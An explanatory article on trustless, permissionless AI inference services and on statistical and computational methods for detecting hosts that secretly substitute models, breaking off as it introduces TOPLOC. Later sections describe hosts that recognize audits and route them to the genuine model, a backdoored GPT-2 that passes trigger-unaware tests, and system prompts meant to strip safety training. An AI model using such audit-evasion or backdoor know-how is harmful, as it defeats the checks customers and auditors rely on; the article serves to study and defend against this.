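# Trustless, permissionless access to AI models, and the risks of AI services without a central operator

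## What "trustless" and "permissionless" mean for an AI service

Developers took the terms "trustless" and "permissionless" from cryptocurrency engineering and now apply them to services that run AI models. Most people use a model through a company that controls the machines, decides who may have an account and can change or withdraw what it sells. Some newer services instead send each request to a stranger's computer. *Permissionless* means that anyone may join such a service as a user, a supplier of machines or both, and that no party can refuse them. *Trustless* applies to a specific claim about the service, such as the claim that an answer came from the model the user asked for. The claim is trustless if the user can check it, or if incentives protect it, without relying on the honesty of whoever supplied the machine.

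That supplier is the *host*. An *operator* is a party that can refuse requests and change or stop the service, and that a court or regulator can order to do so. A service may have thousands of hosts and either one operator or none. The difference matters because a check on the host can establish only whether the right model ran, not whether anyone should have run it for that purpose. If the service has no operator, there may be nobody to ask about the purpose.

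### Models, hashes and ledgers

A language model consists of *weights*, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a program that does arithmetic on them. *Inference* means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. The program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A program that always picks the most likely token ("greedy decoding") should in principle give the same answer each time, while one that draws at random can give two users different answers to the same question.

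Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access through an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. Running a large open-weight model is harder than downloading it. Llama 2 70B, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion weights, needs more than 140 gigabytes of memory, as the cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi noted in *Don’t Trust, Verify* (2024). Few home computers have that much. *Quantization*, storing a model's numbers or computing with them at lower precision, saves memory and money but often lowers quality. Many people who want to use a large open-weight model therefore still rent somebody else's machine.

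A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, that hash is a *commitment*, because altered weights would no longer match it. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together, in blocks that each contain the hash of the previous one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such ledgers as tamper evident and tamper resistant, usually with no central authority such as a bank. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that all the participating computers run in the same way, for example to release a payment once a condition is met. *Staking* means locking up money that a participant will lose for breaking the rules.

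### From trusted third parties to "confidence machines"

The idea of doing without trust predates blockchains. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) objected that designers of security protocols habitually assumed a third party everyone trusted and left the hard part of the problem to it. He had worked on one such party, a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of participants such as web servers. The authority was by far the most expensive component of the system. Verisign, the most popular one, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate when the security software itself cost a few dollars. Szabo also noticed that a party every user must trust ends up deciding who may use the protocol. "Trustless" and "permissionless" therefore have a common root, because engineers who remove the trusted party for security also remove a gatekeeper, even if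 they didn't intend to.

To avoid imprecise language, he replaced "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a substitution he credited to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. He wrote that every protocol still has some vulnerability, and that the usual gain comes from replacing a complex institution with simpler third parties and mathematics.

Bitcoin applied that exchange to money. A digital signature shows that the owner of an electronic coin passed it on, but it doesn't stop the owner from signing the same coin over to two people. A bank prevents this by keeping the ledger. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed giving the ledger to every computer in the network and using *proof-of-work* to settle the order of its entries. Computers race to find a number that, when hashed together with the new block, gives a result starting with a required number of zero bits. Each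 extra zero doubles the average work, but anyone can check the winning number with a single hash. Computers accept the chain with the most work behind it, and they can leave and rejoin at will without identifying themselves.

Nakamoto wanted a payment system based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust", but the system is secure only if honest computers together control more processing power than any cooperating group of attackers. If p is the probability that an honest computer finds the next block and q is the probability that the attacker does, the probability that an attacker z blocks behind ever catches up is (q/p)^z when q is smaller than p, and 1 otherwise. The attacker may also prepare blocks while a seller waits to accept a payment. Taking this into account, a seller who waits for six blocks runs a risk of about 0.02% that an attacker with 10% of the processing power will reverse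 the payment. If the attacker has 30%, the seller must wait for 24 blocks to bring the risk below 0.1%.

In *Visions, Part 2* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that absolute trustlessness does not exist, because some combination of motives would always lead the people who maintain a system to collude against its users. He said that designers of "trustless" systems really try to widen the range of motives people may have while keeping the chance of failure low. He added that trust has no single scale. People trust thousands of strangers a day not to stab them, but would not trust one of those strangers to look after $500, because the stranger would gain by keeping the money.

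The fullest reply from outside the industry is *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020). It draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defined trust as choosing to take a risk on someone who could act otherwise, and confidence as expecting things to work without weighing an alternative. The paper argues that blockchains produce confidence in a procedure, but that this confidence still depends on trust in people: large businesses such as exchanges and mining pools (groups that combine their computing power), the core developers, the currency's holders and users, and regulators. In September 2019 the three largest Bitcoin pools held nearly half of the network's computing power. In 2013, when two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed and the ledger split, the largest pools repaired it by agreeing to go back to the older version. The repair relied on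 a coordinated majority, which Nakamoto's security condition assumes attackers will not have.

The argument is decisive against absolute trustlessness, though Szabo and Buterin had already conceded the point. It does not refute the narrower claim that a user need not trust any one miner to record a payment correctly. Buterin still treats trustlessness as an aim. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* reports that he and two co-authors have called on developers to rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people and platforms.

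### Which claim, against whom, on what assumptions

*Trust in blockchain-based systems* (Becker and Bodó, 2021) defines trust as a relation between parties, and "trustless" becomes usable for AI when treated the same way. Testing whether a service is trustless requires knowing which claim is at stake, who might break it, and what assumptions the protection depends on. At least four such claims matter for an inference service.

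The user wants the model they asked for. The host is the party likely to cheat, through *model substitution*, which means serving a smaller or degraded model under the requested name. In Qureshi's example, the customer asks for the Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, and the host runs the one with 13 billion and keeps the savings.

The user may also want the prompt kept private. A host can harm the user by copying the prompt and still return a perfect answer, so the output does not reveal the copying. Szabo observed that breaches of privacy are often irreversible. A deposit that makes it unprofitable to run the wrong model is weaker protection for a secret, because the secret may be worth more than the deposit and a refund cannot make it secret again.

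A service can become unavailable without any malice. Buterin's example was a service that promises to send a reminder in 25 years, when nobody can say whether the company will last for five. A company can also deliberately end access, as Twitter did in 2015 when it cut the video service Meerkat off from its network of social connections.

The last claim is correct payment. The host can break it by billing for work it did not do, and the customer can break it by refusing to pay. Blockchains handle this claim best because the money is already on the ledger, but the work happens off it. A smart contract therefore needs an *oracle*, an outside party that supplies facts about the world, such as whether a graphics card ran a particular model. Becker and Bodó count this reliance on an oracle among the points where trust is needed again.

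Establishing one of these claims does not help establish another, and each still depends on assumptions. Deposits deter only hosts who care more about the money than about what they could gain by cheating. Special hardware can let a user confirm which program a server has loaded, but it leaves the user vulnerable to the manufacturer, as Szabo said of an early system of that kind. Calling a service "trustless" is therefore informative only if the description states which claim is meant and what it assumes.

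### Why Bitcoin's method does not carry over

Proof-of-work suits strangers because finding a qualifying hash takes an enormous number of attempts but checking it takes only one, so every participant can check the whole history of the ledger. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, explain that inference lacks this advantage because a verifier has to run the model again to check an answer, which takes about as much computation as the original run. A user with the hardware to do that for every request would have little need for a host.

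Repeating the run may not show whether a host was honest either, because two honest hosts can produce different text from the same input. Computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors do not always add in the same order.

A blockchain could run the model itself, with all its computers repeating the calculation and agreeing on the result. Qureshi estimated in March 2024 that a single multiplication of two matrices of the size used in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would cost about $10 billion in blockchain fees and fill every block for roughly a month. Fees change, but the design is inherently wasteful because its security depends on every computer repeating all the work.

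Payment gives hosts more reason to cheat. Millions of people lent idle computers to scientific projects such as SETI@home for nothing, so they had little reason to. Paid hosts can have thin margins, as Lin and Zhang's figures for BeeNet, a small commercial network, show. The owner of a graphics card earns $0.056 per million output tokens. Electricity for those tokens costs $0.078 if the card serves one request at a time at 100 tokens a second, and $0.019 if it handles enough requests together to reach 400 tokens a second. A host without enough customers therefore loses money on honest work, and could reduce its electricity bill by substituting a smaller model.

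Lin and Zhang answer that an inference market can work with a lower standard than Bitcoin's. A shared ledger needs every unit of work to be checkable, but a buyer of inference needs each job to be honest only "in expectation", which random audits and forfeited earnings might secure. That seems right for someone buying ten thousand product labels, though it is less reassuring for someone who needs one important answer. Other engineers use statistical tests, protected hardware or cryptographic proofs, which have different overheads and rely on different assumptions.

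### What permissionless does not mean

NIST (2018) treats the choice between opening a system to anyone and limiting it to selected people as one of the first a blockchain's designers must make. There are also options in between, and *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) sorts protocols by how much their designers may assume about who is taking part. Bitcoin's design assumes nothing. Ouroboros needs some of the participants on a currently known list to be active, Algorand needs all of them to be, and Tendermint uses a list that its designers fix in advance. For an AI service, openness to users and openness to hosts are separate questions, because a network that accepts any machine as a host may still refuse users at a single web address.

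People often use four other words in place of "permissionless", but each means something different. *Decentralized* describes how many parties share control, and those parties can still refuse people access. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) defends decentralized organizations partly because their members can vote on who may use a model. *Open-weight* means that a model's weights are available to download, but a company that serves the model can still demand identification and close accounts. *Anonymous* means that others don't know who a participant is, whereas a permissionless service could record everybody's name. *Uncensored* usually describes a model that its makers have not trained to refuse requests, or from which somebody has removed that training. Both permissionless networks and ordinary companies can offer models that refuse many requests or almost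 none.

Openness can even work against trustlessness, because restricting who can participate can make it easier to believe that participants will not collude. Buterin asked whom people would rather trust to settle share trades: 31 well-vetted banks in different countries, all legally accountable if they collude, or an unknown number of anonymous mining firms. He thought most people would pick the banks.

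### Four services against the definitions

| | Closed laboratory's API | Company reselling an open-weight model, "no logs" | Peer-to-peer market (BeeNet) | Model on one's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What protects the choice of model | Reputation | Reputation, plus comparison with the public weights | Audits by the operator | The user's own check of the file |
| Who else can read the prompt | The company | The company, whatever it promises to delete | The machine's owner | Nobody, if the machine is secure |
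| Who can refuse a user | The company | The company | The operator | Nobody |

Customers of a closed laboratory rely on the company's word, because outsiders do not have the weights and so cannot run a reference copy to compare. Qureshi thought this reliance reasonable for a firm like OpenAI, which has a reputation to lose and whose customers can partly judge the quality. In Buterin's view, people are sure that a large bank will not empty their accounts but much less sure that it will avoid small, deniable tricks. Similarly, an AI customer might not fear outright fraud but still wonder whether the model is quite the same at busy hours.

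The reseller looks more private but is hardly more trustless, because customers cannot check whether it keeps its "no logs" promise. The main gain comes from the open weights, which allow a suspicious customer to run the same model elsewhere and compare answers. If the company closes, another can offer the same model the next day.

BeeNet is the hardest case for these definitions, because Lin and Zhang present it as an early example of a computing centre that anyone can join. According to its public pages, the operator admits contributors, directs jobs according to their sensitivity, holds earnings for seven days and does the audits itself. Lin and Zhang could not confirm how it works internally. All 32 requests they sent were answered, and sixteen of those, run with greedy decoding on two models, gave identical text within each model. But every answer carried the same hardware label, so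 the trial provides little evidence about independently owned machines. They acknowledge that the owner of an ordinary outside machine can read the prompts it receives, and their design sends such machines only jobs whose requesters have agreed to this. They also accept that accounts and verdicts depend on the operator's honesty until independent parties take over the records and audits. BeeNet has distributed hosts but a central operator, so it is not permissionless, nor is it so far trustless on any of the four claims.

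A model run on one's own computer comes closest to being both trustless and permissionless. The user can hash the downloaded file, compare the result with the developer's commitment and then run the model offline. No company can withdraw it, and there is nobody to pay. The user is still vulnerable to the makers of the chip and the operating system, and to the developer, since a matching hash shows only that the file is the published one, not that the model is any good. Szabo wrote that the pioneers of the personal computer wanted its owner to have total control of the software, but that complexity, internet connections and the conflicting interests of software publishers had eroded much of that control. The practical limit is memory, and someone whose computer cannot hold the model they want still has to choose a host.

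## Was it the requested model? Testing a host by its answers

A host returns only text, and nothing in the text proves which model wrote it. Asking the model for its name rarely helps, because a smaller or quantized version will usually give the same name as the original. Researchers have looked instead for statistical differences between the host's answers and those the requested model would give. These tests cost little to run and don't need the host's cooperation. They work well when the host always serves a clearly different model, but much less well when the difference is small or the host swaps the model only some of the time.

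### What counts as the same model

A model's name usually refers to a file of weights, but the same file can give quite different answers depending on how the host runs it. The answers depend on numerical precision and on the *system prompt*, an instruction that the host puts before the user's text and usually hides. The host can shorten the *context length*, the amount of text the model takes into account, and drop part of a long document without telling the user. It chooses the sampling rule, including the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. For models that reason before they answer, it also sets the *reasoning budget*, the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning.

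Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, write a model as π(y | x; φ), the probability of answer y given prompt x and settings φ. A host can then be defined as serving the requested model if, for every prompt, each possible answer has the same probability as under the published weights with the declared settings. The definition compares probabilities because an honest host that samples at random rarely returns the same long answer twice.

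A quantized copy has different weights from the original, so it gives different probabilities. A host that advertises an 8-bit copy as 8-bit gives customers what they asked for, but selling the same copy under the model's plain name is a substitution. Which precisions count as the requested model is partly a matter of convention. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited commercial services in *Model Equality Testing*, they accepted any host whose answers matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, because both are in common use.

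A host that secretly changes the system prompt is not serving the requested model, because the answers have different probabilities, even though the weights are correct and a hash of the file would match. With *speculative decoding*, the user still gets the requested model, although a smaller model helps produce the answer. The small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. The rule for accepting or replacing each drafted token leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. A host that loosened this rule to accept more drafts would save more computation but would no longer be serving the same model.

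Cached answers are harder to classify. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, distinguishes storing the intermediate results of reading a prompt, which speeds up the next request without affecting the probabilities, from storing a finished answer and replaying it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists replay among the ways a provider can avoid running the model. Replay does little harm to someone who asks a question once, provided the right model wrote the stored answer. But if they ask a hundred times to see how much the answers vary, they get the same answer every time, so the host is serving a different model by the definition above.

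### Why honest hosts give different answers

A user who chooses greedy decoding can compare text word for word without using probabilities, but rounding can make this comparison unreliable. The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a large language model needs billions of additions for every token.

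Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the server's workload varies. A server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and its *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide long sums differently for batches of different sizes. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) includes a code example in which the batch size determines how many pieces the kernel cuts the work into. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation had blamed the parallel design of graphics processors, whose many small calculations may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's researchers showed that this is not the main cause by multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one card and getting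 results identical to the last bit. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the lab's work saying that servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

Most rounding differences don't affect the answer, because the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt run 1,000 times with greedy decoding on standard software gave 80 different answers. With kernels that divide sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

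A host can therefore make its answers repeatable, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang that does so. But a customer can't force a host to use it, and the consistent kernels are somewhat slower. Answers also vary with hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), successive generations of Nvidia chips round partial sums in different ways that Nvidia has not officially documented. Even one-word answers vary. Using greedy decoding, Bruckner found that models repeated the same word every time for 90.4% of prompts when a single provider served them, but for only 84.5% when he pooled several providers' answers. A mismatch in the text is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

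### What a host gains by substituting

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, so a host can use fewer or cheaper cards and charge the same price. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare this to the "market for lemons" in economics, where sellers know the quality of a used car and buyers don't. The host knows where it sends each request, but the customer sees only a name and a price. Paying more may not help, since Zhang and colleagues found no measurable relation between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 combinations of model and reseller they tested, although a sample that small could have revealed only a strong one.

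Some substitutions are accidents. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models locally, whose server ignored the requested model's name whenever only one model was running. A customer can't distinguish such an accident from fraud by testing the answers, and the difference may not matter much to one who needed the right model.

### Comparing two samples of answers

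Gao and colleagues treat the task as a standard statistical problem, the *two-sample test*. The user sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, then compares the two sets of answers. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets come from the same distribution. The user decides in advance what chance of accusing an honest host is acceptable, often 5%, and then looks for a test with high *power*, a high chance of catching a dishonest one.

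The number of possible answers makes this difficult. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two samples of a few hundred long answers may not have a single answer in common, even if the same model wrote them all. Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. They take the similarity of two answers to be the number of positions at which both have the same token, and they compare averages:

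discrepancy = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the host's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Statisticians call this quantity the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Suppose the reference model, asked for a random number, answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, while the host's model answers 42 90% of the time and 37 the other 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two host answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches a host answer with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the host had run the reference model, all three probabilities would be 0.5 and the discrepancy would be zero. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this exact-match version to AI agents, comparing the tools they choose instead of the words they write.

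The discrepancy in a real sample is never exactly zero, so the user needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. If the original grouping gives a larger value than 95% of the random splits, the user rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

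Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models that they had quantized or *watermarked* (adjusted so that the text carries a hidden statistical signal). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the median power was 77.4%. When a model had been trained for only 42 additional steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but power fell to about 75% for closely related models such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

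The researchers then audited 31 *endpoints*, meaning particular models at particular companies, covering four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. To be cautious, they set the false-alarm rate at 1%, required a host to differ from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed only if at least half the repetitions rejected it. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. All four endpoints passed at each of Azure, Deepinfra and Together, as did Anyscale's only one. The most expensive single test cost $0.93. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

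The audit shows that these endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, but not why. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a different model. But the right weights run at a lower temperature could also explain the printed samples. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year all three times, while the original varied. Passing the test is also inconclusive. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so either it served these four models at full precision or the test missed the difference.

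### One answer per prompt

The test by Gao and colleagues sends each prompt several times, which ordinary users seldom do and a suspicious host could notice. Zhu and colleagues devised a *rank-based uniformity test* that sends each prompt only once. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights and the hardware to run it, but only during the test. Their experiments used the following procedure.

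1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations, sends each to the host once and limits the answer to 30 tokens.
2. The auditor's own copy writes 100 answers to each prompt with the same settings.
3. The auditor scores all 101 answers to each prompt. At every position, the reference model ranks the whole vocabulary from the most to the least likely token. The score is the average logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens occupy, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
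4. The auditor finds where the host's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 63 of them and equal to 4, its rank is (63 + 4U)/100, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the tie.
5. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks, one for each prompt, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. A host that had lowered the temperature would produce too many low ranks, and a model that often chose words the original considers unlikely would produce too many high ones. The *Cramér–von Mises* statistic measures how far the ranks are from evenly spaced values. For n ranks, it is 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]², where r(i) is the i-th smallest rank.

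To simulate a host that cheats occasionally, Zhu and colleagues sent a varying share of requests to a substitute and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. For a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, the rank test averaged 0.64 and the test by Gao and colleagues 0.63. For a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and Gao's test 0.21. Hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training were easier to detect, with the rank test averaging between 0.86 and 0.90. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral 7B, every test averaged below 0.10, little better than the false-alarm rate of 0.05.

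The researchers also compared two types of Nvidia card running the same model, and the rank test flagged a difference in fewer than 10% of trials, so comparing distributions largely avoids the rounding problem. Exact text can still cause false alarms in the older test, which flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time because that service left out the space at the beginning of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. Two companies' versions of Llama 3.2 3B failed both tests almost every time.

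### What audits of live markets have found

Both tests need a reference that the auditor trusts. For a closed model, the only possible reference is the developer's own API, and some customers turn to resellers because they can't get or afford access to it. Zhang and colleagues studied *shadow APIs*, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't offer them, without disclosing how they obtain it. They searched the code that accompanied research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 have since closed.

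The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. They mainly used LLMmap, a tool that sends prepared questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but their answers differed unusually from the official version's. The researchers also ran the test by Gao and colleagues on up to four sets of questions. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three.

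They built six endpoints, three honest and three not, to measure how often their methods err. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. For the test by Gao and colleagues, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. These rates are reassuring, but they are little evidence of how the methods would perform on other substitutions, because the three tested copied patterns that the audit had already found.

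The 11 mismatches are of quite different kinds. In two, the customer seemed to get a larger model than the one ordered, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, which a host trying to save money would have no reason to supply. In two others, a newer Gemini seemed to replace an older one. Two services sold as GPT-5 a model that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a demanding mathematics competition, which is hard to believe of such a small model. Perhaps the services mixed several models, or perhaps LLMmap misidentified the model. The evidence is more consistent where accuracy also collapsed, as with one service's "GPT-4o mini", which matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and did much worse in mathematics.

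Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three services but answered about 37% of medical examination questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services removed or cut the model's reasoning budget. If they are right, customers got the genuine weights but not the model they had ordered, and a fingerprint was the wrong test for detecting the difference.

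Bruckner's audit needs far less text. It relies on the fact that language models are bad at being random, which researchers first investigated in 2023, according to *FLIPS* (2026). Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. Bruckner made ten such requests, including for a number, a color, an animal and a coin flip, in four languages. He sent them to 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, and repeated each request up to 30 times. The 326,047 responses cost him $34.44.

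He measured the distance between two sets of answers by their *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Two halves of the same model's answers to one request had a median distance of 0.075, while answers from different models had a median of 0.489. An auditor must choose a cut-off distance for deciding that two sets came from different models. At the cut-off where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, the error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 queries.

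An error rate of 7.3% is good for a screening test but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were dishonest, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Bruckner also measured this rate by passing one model off as another, so an auditor can't infer from it how often the method would catch a quantized copy.

Among 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten differed by more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is too low to support Bruckner's description of the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, but the most extreme pair fits it. Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, compared with a median of 0.463 for different models. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own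 model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples of a single model usually are. He calls these findings deviations rather than fraud, since an update or an openly declared quantization could explain some of them.

A fingerprint that is easy to collect can also fail on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service reports for a prompt reveals the model's family. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it. But it could be applied to only half of the endpoint pairs the study had set aside for testing, and among those it recognized only half of the related pairs.

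### Hosts that cheat only some of the time

A host can make detection harder by answering only some requests with the substitute. Take the earlier example, in which the reference model answers 42 with probability 0.5 and the substitute with probability 0.9. If the host uses the substitute for a share s of requests, the probability of 42 becomes 0.5 + 0.4s. The user knows the reference distribution and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula for the number of queries is

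n ≈ [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)², where p = 0.5 + 0.4s.

The difference p − 0.5 shrinks in proportion to s, and n varies inversely with the square of that difference, so a share ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as many queries. The last column of the table assumes the user has a question to which the substitute always gives an answer that the reference model never gives. The user would then only have to wait for one such answer to prove the substitution.

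| Share of requests answered by the substitute | Queries needed with the random-number question | Queries needed if one substituted answer is proof |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 47 | 3 |
| 10% | about 1,200 | 16 |
| 1% | about 120,000 | 161 |

At Bruckner's average cost per response, 1,200 queries would cost about 13 cents and 120,000 about $13. The host also saves less when it uses the substitute for a smaller share of requests, so an auditor who can detect a 10% share has already ruled out most of the profit. Small differences between models are a worse problem. If the substitute were a good quantized copy that answered 42 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, the user would need nearly 20,000 queries even if the host used it for every request, and about two million if the host used it for 10%. With differences this small, an honest host with different hardware or an unusual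 batch size might differ from the reference by as much as a dishonest one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied these evasions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and judged software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on text took many queries and still missed subtle substitutions. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which are far more informative than the text alone, but methods that relied on them failed because of ordinary variation between honest runs. The paper proposes protected hardware instead. Its verdict is right for an 8-bit copy or a host that mixes models, but too harsh for a host that swaps in an unrelated model for every request, since the other studies caught such swaps for less than a dollar. Token probabilities may also prove more useful than Cai and colleagues found. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that these probabilities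 satisfy a geometric constraint specific to each model, which someone without the weights can't feasibly imitate, though its method for extracting the constraint has so far been tried on small models.

### Hosts that recognize the test

All the calculations above assume that the host treats a test like any other request. A host that can recognize tests can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one, and no number of queries will expose it. Tests are easy to recognize if they come from a published list or ask the same thing many times, since servers already check for repeated prompts to reuse earlier work. *AdaptPrint* (2026), another fingerprinting method, explicitly assumes that the model stays the same during the test.

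The best defense is to make tests look like normal use. Zhu and colleagues draw their prompts from real conversations for this reason, but they did not try their test against a host that knew exactly how it worked. Bruckner points out that there are endless ways to ask for a random color, so a host can't keep a list of them all. A host might train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's favorite colors and numbers, but he argues that imitating it on every everyday question would come close to running it. This is plausible, but he left for later work an experiment that would support it, which is to check whether rewording a question preserves the fingerprint.

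Whether an audit detects an altered model can depend more on the auditor's questions than on what the host has changed. *Trust from afar* (2026) tested altered versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One version switched to the genuine model whenever a challenge was made of repeated tokens. It passed every challenge of that kind, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of text exposed it. Another contained a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. It passed on every ordinary kind of text and failed the first question designed with the trigger in mind, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't design such a question. The paper concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a host that switches models during an audit, and suggests adding a cryptographic proof to each response.

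Services that rely on strangers' machines make both problems worse. A company's endpoint has a name and a history, and one audit can serve thousands of customers. In a network of independent hosts, a good result for one machine is not evidence about another, and a host that fails may be able to return under a new name. Passing every test shows only that a host's answers are plausible on average. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, these tests compare distributions and do not tie an answer to a particular random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices. They can't confirm that the right model wrote a given answer. Checking a single answer requires having the model's weights and repeating some of the host's computation.

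## Checking a host by repeating part of its computation

Anyone who has a model's weights can check an answer by running the model on it again. This *verifier* may be the customer, another host or an auditor. The check takes about as many multiplications as the original run, but it can be done in much less time because the answer already exists.

### Why checking is faster than writing

A host must write an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. This is called *decoding*. For every new token, the graphics card reads all the model's weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed the prompt and answer into the model together and compute what the model would have predicted at every position in one parallel pass, called *prefill*. For an answer of 500 tokens, the host reads the weights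 about 500 times and the verifier reads them only once.

Estimates of how much faster checking is than generation vary widely. *DiFR* puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decoding. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model with the help of untrusted machines, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. Part of the difference between these estimates probably comes from batching, because a busy host shares each reading of the weights among many customers' answers. In either case, the verifier needs enough memory to hold the model.

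### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

The host can make the check more sensitive by sending evidence along with the text. The most direct evidence is the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them per token, or about 8 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculated that storing the last layer's activations from a 70-billion-weight model for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes. An ordinary hash of the activations would be far shorter, but a single rounding difference would change it completely.

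TOPLOC replaces the hash with a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. It works as follows.

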